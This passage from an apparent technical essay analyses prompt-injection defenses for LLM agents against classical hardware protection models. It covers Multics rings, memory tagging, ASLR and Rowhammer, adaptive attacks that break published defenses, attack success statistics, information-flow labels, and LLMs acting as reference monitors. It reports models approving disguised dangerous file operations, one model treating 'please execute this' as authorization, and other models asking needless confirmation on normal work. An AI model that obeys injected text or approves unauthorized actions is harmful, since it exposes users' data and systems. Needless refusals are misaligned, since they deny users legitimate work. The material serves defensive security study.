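They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of attacks and no loss of usefulness. But the training examples make the task easier than it would be in practice. In the examples with attacks, the injected instruction is in ring 3 and the document around it is in ring 2. A harness that could pick out the injected sentence could just delete it. If the harness instead labeled text by source, the whole page would be in ring 3, and these examples don't train the model to summarize ring 3 text.

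Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, label the whole tool output as untrusted and give each head its own gates. A head that would have collected information in proportion to eˢ now does so in proportion to

σ(g) · eˢ

where σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the head and on the labels of the two tokens. The reasoning is that heads specialize. Training can close the gates of heads that help the model follow instructions, while heads that copy or analyze text continue to read the page. The group trained only the gates, 18,432 numbers for gpt-oss-20b, on pairs of responses like SecAlign's.

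They tested the gates with RL-Hammer, an attack in which a second language model learns by trial and error to rewrite injections until they work. The most successful version for each target had these success rates:

| Model | No added defense | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Without an added defense, gpt-oss-20b had resisted all the benchmark's fixed attacks. The 10% success rate may not be the highest an attacker could achieve. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, because the one trained against the gates succeeded too rarely to learn much. An attacker with access to the weights still reached 50%, although this took about three times as much computation as attacking the same model without gates. Shilov and colleagues accept that no finite set of tests can establish security.

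Their accuracy results also support the designers' argument in a way that attack rates do not. When a prompt contained a solved math problem followed by a new one, Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly 94% of the time and the version with gates 93%. The SecAlign version scored 2%, often because it answered the solved example instead. It had apparently learned this shortcut from training data in which each prompt held a single task. The gates were trained on similar data but did not learn it, probably because they can change little of the model. A reliable label makes such limited training possible because the model doesn't have to learn where each text came from.

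The gates also made the models perform worse on some tasks. With no attack, Llama 3.3 70B completed 34% of one set of agent tasks without the gates and 18% with them. When the group asked gpt-oss-20b to summarize emails and report any injected instructions, it reported 11% of them without the gates and 3% with them. The rotation method did much worse as a defense for agents. It left gpt-oss-20b almost unable to call tools, even though three of the method's designers took part in the comparison and the group tried several ways of adapting it. Earlier tests of the method's usefulness had involved only single requests and responses.

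The labels also do not follow information as it moves. Shilov and colleagues treat the model's own output as trusted, so if the model copies a sentence from an untrusted page into its reasoning, the copy has a trusted label. The effective ring on Multics prevented this kind of promotion for addresses.

A network can contain a restriction as strict as a processor's. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, proves that if software blocks every path out of a marked stretch of text, replacing that text with any other of the same length leaves the computation elsewhere unchanged. If an agent's software marked a page this way, the page's author could not influence the agent through its words, but the agent could not summarize the page either. Any restriction loose enough to allow a summary also lets through some influence from an injected sentence, and training has to determine what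 the model does with it.

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) applies an equally strict rule to parts of the network. Some models contain modules called experts, only a few of which run for each token. In this design, software outside the model sets an authorization bit that no prompt can change, and private experts run only if the bit is 1. A missing or malformed bit counts as 0, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. If the software and hardware around the model work correctly, an unauthorized request cannot activate a private expert. But the bit applies to the whole request, so the user's words and the page's words still go through the same experts.

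## Chance failures in hardware and in models

Researchers report the success rates of trained defenses as percentages, and a supporter of those defenses can object that hardware protections also fail some of the time. Some protections in current phones and laptops let an attacker through with a known probability, and memory chips sometimes lose the bits that protection depends on. If engineers accept a 1-in-16 chance of failure in a processor, it may seem inconsistent to distrust a language model that fails 1 time in 20.

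### Odds that come from a secret

The 1-in-16 chance comes from memory tagging, a feature of recent Arm processors that catches programs running past the end of a buffer or using memory they have already freed. The processor keeps a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for every 16 bytes of memory. When a program asks for a block of memory, the software that hands out memory picks a random tag and puts it on the block and in unused bits of the pointer to it. On each access, the processor compares the two tags and traps if they differ. When the program frees the block, the block gets a new tag, so old pointers usually stop working.

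A program cannot set CHERI's single-bit tag, but here an attacker who can alter a pointer can write any of the 16 tags into it. An attacker who doesn't know the right tag has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it. A wrong guess makes the program trap and usually crash, which may also alert its developer to the bug. But if neighboring blocks always get different tags, a buffer overflow into the next block always traps.

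Address space layout randomization uses a larger secret. To get around non-executable memory, attackers can make a program run instructions it already contains, but they need to know where those instructions are. The operating system therefore shifts a program's libraries by a random distance each time the program starts. By default, 64-bit Linux on x86 processors uses 28 random bits, which gives about 268 million possible positions. A wrong guess usually sends the program to an address where it has no usable memory, and the processor traps.

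Engineers can calculate these odds without knowing how clever the attacker is, because no guess is better than any other. If there are N equally likely values and the system draws a new one after each failure, the chance of success within n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. If the value stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess, and the chance is n/N.

How much protection this gives depends on how far a wrong guess sets the attacker back. In 2004, Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on 32-bit Linux, where the position had only 16 random bits. The server replaced each crashed process with another that had the same layout, so they could keep guessing, and they succeeded in 216 seconds on average. The move to 64-bit addresses helped far more than a new layout after every crash would have, since that would only have doubled the expected number of guesses, from about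 33,000 to about 66,000.

If the secret leaks, the calculation no longer applies. All the addresses in a library shift together, so one leaked address reveals the rest, and an attacker's chance of success rises from 1 in 268 million to near certainty. Processors can also leak memory tags. In 2024, researchers from Seoul National University, Samsung and Georgia Tech published TikTag, an attack that makes the processor test a tag on instructions it will later discard. As with Meltdown, the result shows up in the cache. A wrong guess causes no trap, and the attack found the right tag more than 95% of the time in under four seconds. Apple added measures against such leaks when it brought memory tagging to the iPhone 17. After a leak, an operator can at least restart the program to get a new secret.

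### Rowhammer

Rowhammer fits the objection better because it involves no secret. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can disturb the charge in neighboring rows by accessing the same rows very often, which can flip bits in memory the program has no permission to access. They found these errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google flipped a bit in a page table and gave an ordinary program write access to all of the computer's physical memory. Only the kernel is supposed to edit page tables, but the attack changed one without any instruction that broke this rule.

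Nobody can calculate the odds of a flip from the chip's design, since the odds vary from one module to the next. Failed attempts cause no trap, and a cell that has flipped once tends to flip again, so an attacker can search for a weak cell and then reuse it. The first repairs also relied on recognizing attacks. Manufacturers built circuits into DDR4 memory that were meant to detect rows with unusually frequent accesses and refresh their neighbors. In 2020, researchers in Amsterdam and Zurich bypassed these circuits on 13 of 42 modules by using access patterns that the circuits failed to track. The DDR5 standard has since gained an option to count the accesses to every row, which doesn't depend on predicting an attack's access pattern.

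So hardware can fail in ways that an attacker can search for. But Rowhammer is a defect by a clear engineering standard, which is that a stored bit should keep its value until something writes to it. When a model obeys a sentence on a web page, the hardware and software have computed the function f exactly as the weights define it. There is no faulty part to replace, so the developer can only change f through training.

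### Why the wording matters

Suppose an attacker puts the text a on a web page, and let q(a) be the probability that an agent reading it does what the attacker wants. q(a) can lie between 0 and 1 partly because the model samples its tokens at random. But this randomness doesn't protect the agent the way a random tag protects a program, because the attacker chooses a, and q(a) may be close to 0 for one wording and close to 1 for another. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the same command succeeded in 2% or 70% of attempts depending on how the page introduced it.

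An attack success rate is an average over the m attacks in a test:

reported rate = [q(a₁) + q(a₂) + … + q(aₘ)] / m

An attacker wants the largest q(a) he can find, which can be high even if the average is low. With a random tag, every guess has the same chance, so the largest chance equals the average.

A failed attempt may also have no consequences for the attacker. The agent ignores the sentence and summarizes the page as usual. The attacker can test wordings on his own copy of the product, where the victim can't see the attempts. A wording that works is likely to work against other agents that use the same model in a similar setup, until the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Address randomization, by contrast, gives each computer its own secret, so a lucky guess on one doesn't help an attacker with another.

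Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives reasons to think real attackers have a harder time than this. They usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good when the agent runs inside a company with private tools and instructions, but weaker when it is a popular product that anyone can install and practice attacking.

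### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n fail. For a 4-bit memory tag, p = 1/16, and P(n) is 48% for ten attempts and 99.8% for a hundred. Memory tagging is useful because an attacker seldom gets that many.

Anthropic published comparable figures for a language model when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Willison (2025) transcribed them from the company's chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The single-attempt rate is lower than the 6.25% for a memory tag.

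These figures are for agents that use tools. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.5 (2025) describes the test, a benchmark from Gray Swan. Thousands of people had refined attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several of those models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the same three figures as results for coding, but Anthropic tested coding separately, with different numbers of attempts.

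| Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent | If 61% of scenarios were weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 61.0% |

The formula predicts almost certain success after a hundred attempts, far above the reported 63.0%, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 7.7% chance of success in 61% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 39%, the averages, shown in the last column, come close to the reported figures. By the hundredth attempt, at least one attempt would have succeeded in nearly every scenario where success is possible, and further attempts would not succeed in the others.

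That split is an illustration, and other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well. Attempts within a scenario may also resemble each other, so if one fails, the next probably will too. But whenever p varies between scenarios, whatever the exact split, the average chance of a break-in after several attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

A user can't tell from the average whether her agent is in a resistant scenario, where it may withstand every attack in the test, or a weak one, where it will almost certainly fail against a persistent attacker.

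The pattern is clearer in newer results, because Anthropic now reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table gives results for models with extended reasoning switched on. The Claude models had no additional safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some, since Anthropic tested it through OpenAI's public service. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

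| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Scenarios broken | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 31% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
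| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical interface. About 15 of the attacker's 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average rate of 0.54%, but all the successes came in the same scenario. The rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

Even if 200 attempts on a scenario all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit assumes the next attacker uses the same kinds of attack. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended reasoning, even after 200 attempts per scenario, and planned to develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against its successor, Opus 4.6, failed in coding. In a graphical interface, however, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of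 the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The model and the attacker may both have changed between those tests, so the difference can't be attributed to either one.

For the same reason, the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is worse at coding than Opus 4.5. For Opus 5, the attacker trained on earlier models and the same 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then ran the resulting attacks on Opus 5. That attacker succeeded in 7.03% of its attempts on Opus 4.8 and broke 23 of the 40 scenarios, so Opus 5 was a large improvement on the model before it.

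Progress has not been steady. On the benchmark behind the 63.0% figure, the rate at a hundred attempts was 6.0% for Opus 4.7 but 9.6% for the newer Opus 4.8, according to *The model regressed. The harness shipped*. Those figures may cover a different selection of attacks from the 2025 chart. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its models did too well for the scores to distinguish them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests.

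### Attackers who know the defense

The rates above are for models with general training against attacks. Researchers have also proposed many specific defenses, often reporting attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defenses with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or optimized with knowledge of the defense. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

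They argued that most earlier tests had used a fixed list of known attacks, or an automatic method that nobody had adjusted to the defense. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power. The group therefore set no tight limit on computation and chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. They used several automated methods and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacks hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring software.

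| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized prompt against jailbreaks | 96 to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data field | Every case tested |
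| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the proper instruction | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

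On a benchmark of agent tasks, the fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defenses, since the tests differed. They also didn't try to measure how much effort an attack takes, so the table doesn't show whether an attacker needs a minute of computing time or days, although an attacker who needs days is less of a threat.

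Data Sentinel and MELON look a little like address randomization because they depend on a secret, but the length of a secret determines an attacker's odds only if he has no way around it. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden key to repeat and treats the outside text as an attack if the model fails to repeat it. An attacker doesn't have to guess the key. He needs text that changes the agent's real task but still lets the model repeat the key, and many wordings might do that. MELON looks for tool calls that appear even when the user's request is absent. The group's attacks beat it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defense.

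On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest's participants together succeeded in every case. Counting a defense as broken when only one of hundreds of people succeeds is a strict standard, but a reasonable one, because attackers on the internet can copy whatever worked for that person.

Other groups had reached similar conclusions about particular methods. Narisetty and colleagues summarize experiments by Jia and colleagues, who optimized attacks against StruQ and SecAlign on two benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, attacks on StruQ scored about 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.80 to 1.00 on the other, while attacks on SecAlign scored 0.88 and 0.46. Pandya and colleagues used knowledge of the models' internal structure to break StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, with success rates of up to 85 to 95% on prompts not used to develop the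 attack. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's weights this way, but Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ and Meta SecAlign with methods that work on the text alone.

Their explanation comes from earlier work on image classifiers. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks learned to resist little beyond that set. Training helped more when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier, but only against the kinds of attack they generated. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red, which searches for attacks that work, is closer to this second method, so the newest models may not fail at the same rates as the twelve defenses that failed in 2025. Those failures still show that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is poor evidence of what a new attacker could achieve.

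### What mathematics can rule out

A model that ignored every web page would never obey instructions in one, so no one can prove that all models are vulnerable. A proof of vulnerability has to assume something about what the model can do or how it works.

Yotam Wolf and colleagues did this in 2023 by treating a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. Let α be the weight of the bad source, and let s₁, …, sₙ be the sentences of a prompt. After the model has read them, the odds that it is continuing in the bad source's manner are

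α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s₁, …, sₙ)/P_good(s₁, …, sₙ)

P_bad and P_good are the probabilities that each source assigns to the prompt. If every sentence multiplies the second factor by at least e^β, then n sentences multiply it by at least e^(βn). A prompt of about (1/β) log(1/α) sentences is enough to make the odds roughly even, however small α is. If training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million, the attacker only needs a prompt about twice as long.

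The conclusion follows if the model is a mixture of this kind, training leaves α above zero, the attacker can find sentences that keep favoring the bad source, and the prompt fits in the context window. Nobody has established that real models are such mixtures. Training could also change how a model responds to long hostile prompts, which a fixed mixture doesn't allow for.

A 2025 proof by Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues shows that there can be models for which no efficient filter can screen out harmful prompts before the model reads them. Harmful prompts look the same as harmless ones to any filter with much less computing power than the model, because only the model has enough to recover the hidden request. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, including that some puzzles take a minimum amount of computation to solve. It rules out a filter that protects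 every possible model while using much less computing power than the model. It doesn't imply that filters fail on the prompts attackers write today, or that a filter as powerful as the model would fail.

Filters also have a simpler limit that doesn't involve cryptography. Whether an agent should follow a page's installation directions depends on what the user asked for. A filter that checks only the page must allow or block the directions for everyone, so it will be wrong for some users. A filter that also checks the user's request can avoid this mistake, but it has to infer what the user meant to allow.

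None of these arguments apply to a rule that limits what an agent can do. If a harness gives the agent no way to send data, the agent can't leak the private file, whatever the page causes the model to write.

### When a low rate is enough

Lowering the attack success rate p still reduces harm. If M agents each read a malicious page once, the expected number of successful attacks is M × p. With 10,000 agents, that is about 310 successes at the 3.1% rate Anthropic measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 20 at the 0.2% rate for Opus 5. The attacker may also give up if successes become too rare to justify the effort, and more failed attempts give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

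Safeguards around the model can lower the rate further. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, giving the attacker 100 attempts per environment, and reported a success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 5 in the browser, it combined a detector that inspects incoming text with a classifier that can block tool calls, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the same attacks would probably succeed in fewer than 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both layers, but the two failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, and attackers look for text that gets past both.

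A small remaining failure rate is acceptable if each failure does little damage and someone can repair it. An agent that sorts newsletters into folders could misfile one in a thousand without much harm. A small rate is also acceptable if most errors are accidents, since ordinary web pages aren't written to find the model's weak points. It may also be acceptable if attackers can rarely reach the agent's inputs and the operator watches for repeated attempts and can shut the agent down.

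A low rate of successful attacks is not enough when a single success is a disaster, as when the agent holds the key that signs a company's software updates. It is also not enough when an attacker can choose among many agents, or practice until he finds a wording that works reliably. The relevant probability for that wording is q(a), which may be close to 1 even if the published rate is 0.2%. Failures are also not spread evenly when millions of people use the same model, because one wording can succeed against many of them at once.

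Narisetty and colleagues write that a defense whose failures accumulate with repetition "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". They describe the probability of failure as climbing toward certainty. The Opus 4.5 figures do not fully support this, since they rise much more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. But a curve that flattens in one test does not set an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success outside it. Anthropic expected determined attackers with enough time to do better than its tests of Opus 4.5 showed. Willison concluded from the same figures that developers should assume, when designing applications, that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

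## A language model tested as a reference monitor

Attack success rates measure how often a model's defenses fail, but not which of the classical guarantees a model could give in principle. To examine that, suppose the model's judgment is the only safeguard. The system prompt tells the agent on the user's laptop to ask her before sending a file anywhere, and the harness executes every tool call the model writes. The model now has to provide the guarantees that used to come from a processor and a kernel.

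### Checks, tampering and proof

When a Multics program stored a number, the processor compared ring numbers before writing to memory. A model has no such separate step when it writes a tool call. It computes the next token from everything in the context window, and if the tokens form a call that sends the private file, the harness sends it. The model may have compared the user's instruction with the page's, but nothing in the function f requires it to.

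A designer can add the missing step by having the harness run the model a second time on each proposed tool call and ask whether to allow it. The harness, which is ordinary software, then guarantees that every tool call is checked, but the model's decision still depends on its training.

Anderson also required that a program be unable to alter the check that governs it. A web page cannot change a model's weights, so in a narrow sense the model is better protected than the tables that ordinary programs could overwrite in Windows 95. But the rule the model applies depends on both its weights and its context window, and whoever wrote the page wrote part of that context. A processor would have the same weakness if its comparison circuit took the running program's text as an extra input.

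Verification in advance looks even less likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible pages of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can test them all. A processor must also handle an enormous number of programs, but it reduces each access to a few small numbers, so engineers can work through the cases. No known method does the same for a large language model. A proof would also need a formal statement of correct behavior, and no one has a formal version of "ignore the page's instructions unless the user wanted them followed."

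In an audit published in October 2026, Li and colleagues graded eleven kinds of defense against Anderson's requirements. Four of them rely on the model's own behavior:

| Defense | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Spotlighting | No | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy | Partly | No | No |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Partly | No | No |

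All seven defenses outside the model met the first two requirements. Li and colleagues give the same reasons for failing the defenses inside it: the model may not follow the rule, injected text shares the model's input and can override the rule, and nobody can inspect a neural network well enough to confirm what it will do.

The two "partly" grades are hard to defend. Li and colleagues do not explain them, and their text contradicts one of them by listing the instruction hierarchy among the defenses that fail all three requirements "by construction." They may have given these grades because training changes the weights, which take part in computing every token and, unlike a system prompt, cannot drop out when software shortens a long conversation. That is an advantage over a written rule, but Anderson's requirement concerns the check, not the machinery that might carry it out. The hardware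 of GCOS III also ran all the time, yet it failed the requirement because it suspended the check during much of the operating system's work.

The grades may instead reflect that trained models resist most attacks. But resisting most attacks does not guarantee that the comparison always happens, and an attacker can look for the cases in which it does not. A plain "no" would be more consistent. Trained defenses have the strongest claim to partial credit for resistance to tampering, since a page cannot change the model's weights, but Li and colleagues give them none for that.

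### Labels, gates and defaults

Unforgeable labels carry over best to language models, because ordinary software inserts the role markers and privilege labels. But a CHERI processor blocks an access when its tag is cleared, while a model only learns to respect its labels, and the style of a text can influence the model more than a genuine tool marker does.

Text can also gain privilege without anything like a Multics gate. If the model copies a sentence from the page into its reasoning, the copy gains influence without any software approving the change. When the user asks the agent to follow a page's installation directions, her request works like a gate, but the model determines how much it lets through.

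*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate for agents. When the software blocks a tool call, the call can go ahead only with a ruling from an authority outside the agent's model (a person, a fixed rule or another model). The ruling covers only that call and doesn't change the session's privilege level, so the next blocked call needs its own ruling. The agent's model can't forge a ruling through any text it writes.

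Denial by default has no direct equivalent in a model. A processor traps if no rule grants an access, but a model has no state in which no rule applies. Its next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so it always produces some token, and it refuses only if training has made refusal the likely output. Developers can train it to refuse when uncertain, but that requires the model to detect its uncertainty, which a persuasive page can prevent.

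### The same request, five times

A processor gives the same answer whenever the same program makes the same access under the same settings. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how far this holds for Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. All three models received the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed computer operations, five times per operation, at temperature zero.

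Thirty of the operations were normal work, and 30 were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files. Another 59 were dangerous operations disguised by an unusual form, like an abbreviated file name or a Python command in place of a shell command. The other 31 tested altered or reused approvals and faulty conditions such as a missing policy file. The table counts the majority verdict over five runs.

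| Model | Disguised operations let through | Normal operations not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |

Counting single verdicts across all three models, they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

These error rates overstate the problem in one respect. The models could answer that the agent should execute the operation, ask for approval or refuse, and Jing counts "ask" as permission because an agent working alone might approve its own request. But the system prompt required asking, and "ask" would have been a correct answer if a person had been there to say no.

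This caveat does not account for GPT-6 Astra's errors. It answered "execute" in 67.3% of its calls and "ask" in the rest, and it never refused. Even if it executed every normal operation, it must have approved at least 59% of the other calls outright, most of which involved dangerous operations. Jing found that it treated the words "please execute this" alone as authorization. The other two models were sometimes too cautious. On normal operations, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of calls and DeepSeek in 62.7%.

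The models were also inconsistent. The least consistent model gave the same verdict in all five runs for only 48.7% of operations, and the most consistent did so for 71.3%. Of the 2,250 attempted calls, one did not complete and 85 gave no verdict that software could read. These failures explain some of the disagreement, but verdicts differed between runs in at least 163 of the 450 combinations of model and operation, and the 86 failed calls can account for at most 86 of those. An attacker who gets a refusal may therefore succeed by repeating the same request. Ordinary code in the harness can at least restore denial by default for unreadable verdicts by treating them as refusals.

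Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but a monitor should also give the same answer to requests that differ only in form, as the Multics hardware did. The models let dangerous operations through more often when an unusual form disguised them. The disguised and undisguised operations were not matched pairs, so the difference between 94.7% and 78.1% doesn't exactly measure the effect of the disguise.

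### Noninterference and the summary

Consistency is about one request at a time. A broader guarantee would be that a low-privilege source cannot affect high-privilege behavior at all. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this precisely as noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

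Let w be the sequence of commands from all users, and let w₋G be the same sequence with the commands of group G deleted. Write out(u, w) for what user u sees after the system has carried out w. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

out(u, w) = out(u, w₋G)

People often apply this definition to secrets, with G as the users who handle secret data and G′ as those who must not learn it. To protect an agent's behavior, we can take G as the people who write web pages and G′ as everyone who sees what the agent does with the user's authority. Changing a page must change nothing that G′ sees. Because a model's output is random, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares probabilities instead of single outputs. The probability of each visible result must stay the same when the untrusted input changes, leaving aside runs that never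 finish.

A useful summarizer violates this condition because its summary depends on the page it reads. If one page reports that rents rose and another that they fell, their summaries should differ. A model that satisfied the condition would produce any given summary with the same probability whichever page it read.

Designers therefore need a weaker requirement, under which the page may change the content of an answer but not which actions the agent takes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to the parts of a tool call. The agent may read and quote untrusted text, but that text has no authority to choose the tool or mark an action as approved. In the running example, the sentence about the private file could appear in the summary but not cause a second tool call.

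Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a task that meets the weaker requirement. A user asks an agent to summarize her top three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The agent has to read the emails and send one message to that colleague whatever the emails contain, so only the text of the message varies. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. A request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app is data dependent, because the right tool calls depend on what is on the list. The weaker requirement rules out that task unless the user allows the list to have some influence on the agent's actions.

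The content of an answer can also do harm. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), an attacker can bias an agent's decisions through the data it must read to make them, without disguising that data as a command. For example, irrelevant claims in a CV could raise its score even if the CV contains no instructions. The paper proposes "judgment integrity," which requires decisions to depend only on data relevant to the task. But no fixed rule can identify the relevant parts of every CV, so meeting this requirement still depends on the model's judgment.

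### One page lowers the whole session

To enforce the weaker requirement, a harness has to know whether the page influenced a tool call. On Multics, the effective ring answered that kind of question for addresses. Applied to a context window whose n tokens come from rings r₁ to rₙ, the same rule gives

effective ring = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

since any token may influence the next one. Costa and colleagues propagate their labels in the same way, so that whatever the model writes takes the combined label of everything it has read.

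Suppose the developer's instructions are in ring 0, the user's messages in ring 1 and web pages in ring 3. Only rings 0 and 1 can write to the user's notes. The user asks the agent to summarize a web page and save the summary in her notes.

| Event | Effective ring afterwards |
|---|---|
| The harness loads the developer's instructions | 0 |
| The user makes her request | 1 |
| The model writes a call to fetch the page | 1 |
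| The harness adds the page to the context window | 3 |
| The model writes the summary | 3 |
| The model writes a call to save the summary | 3, so the harness refuses |

The user wanted the summary saved, and the page may have been harmless. If she now types "yes, save it," she adds text from ring 1, but the maximum is still 3. Kravchenko and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their labels, that a session's trust level can stay the same or fall but never rise. No further reading can make such a blocked call acceptable.

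Allowing the write would spread the problem to other sessions. In *Tether* (2026), a system that monitors agents, whatever an agent writes to a file gets the combined label of the agent's context window. The user's notes would then fall to ring 3, and so would any later session that read them. An agent that operates a graphical interface has this problem from the start because the screen mixes trusted and untrusted content. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) concludes that treating the whole screen as untrusted "would keep integrity but make the agent useless."

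A more precise rule would lower the level of only those tool calls that the page influenced, but the text of a call does not show whether the page influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a certain tool if an email contains the word "urgent." The word affects the action without appearing in the tool call, and the harness cannot trace the decision because it takes place inside the network's weights.

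Costa and colleagues describe a workaround for this from Siddiqui and colleagues, who estimate which messages affected a response and then generate it again from those messages alone. The new response can have a better label because the model did not read the other messages. This helps when the page is irrelevant, but not when the response has to summarize it.

The instruction hierarchy avoids the loss of function because the model still saves the summary as the user asked after reading the page. But this is safe only if the page's instructions had no effect on the model. The Multics designers introduced the effective ring to avoid making a similar assumption about a privileged program.

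### What a model can judge

Protection rings cannot check whether a request makes sense. If a user may send a file, the processor and kernel will let her agent send it to her accountant or to a thief. A model can read the request, the file and the recipient's address to distinguish the message that serves her purpose from the one that does not. It can also catch accidental commands that the user's permissions allow, such as one that would delete the wrong folder.

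*AgentKernel* makes a related argument that checks on system calls can miss harmful content. An injected instruction in a tool's response is well-formed data and breaks no rule about files or network connections. If a false entry in an agent's memory leads the agent to write something harmful, the operating system can't distinguish that from any other permitted write. A check on the meaning of the content could catch both.

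Judgment also helps in cases nobody foresaw. Fixed rules can become as complicated as Tymshare's and still miss something. In Jing's tests, a gate that matched command strings let through 43.6% of the disguised operations that could run, because attackers could express a forbidden operation in ways the rules did not list. A model can recognize that a Python command and a shell command delete the same file. A person can also give it an instruction such as "don't share anything the client would consider confidential," which no one could turn into a complete list of files.

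This is a good case for relying on the model where a fixed rule would be too crude and a mistake would do little damage, but it is weaker against an attacker. The model has to read a page or a command to judge what it means, so an attacker can write the text to influence the verdict. Hiding the text would remove that influence, but also the information the model needs. Jing concludes that models and fixed rules fail in different ways. Rules miss unusual ways of writing a command, while models can be misled by wording that sounds like authorization.

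A correct judgment also has no effect unless software acts on it. In many agents, a model reviews the plans. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, found that the surrounding software often recorded the model's warning but continued the run. Wang inserted malicious steps into agents' plans and changed only whether a warning stopped the run. Attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when the software ignored warnings and 10.8% of the time when a warning stopped the run.

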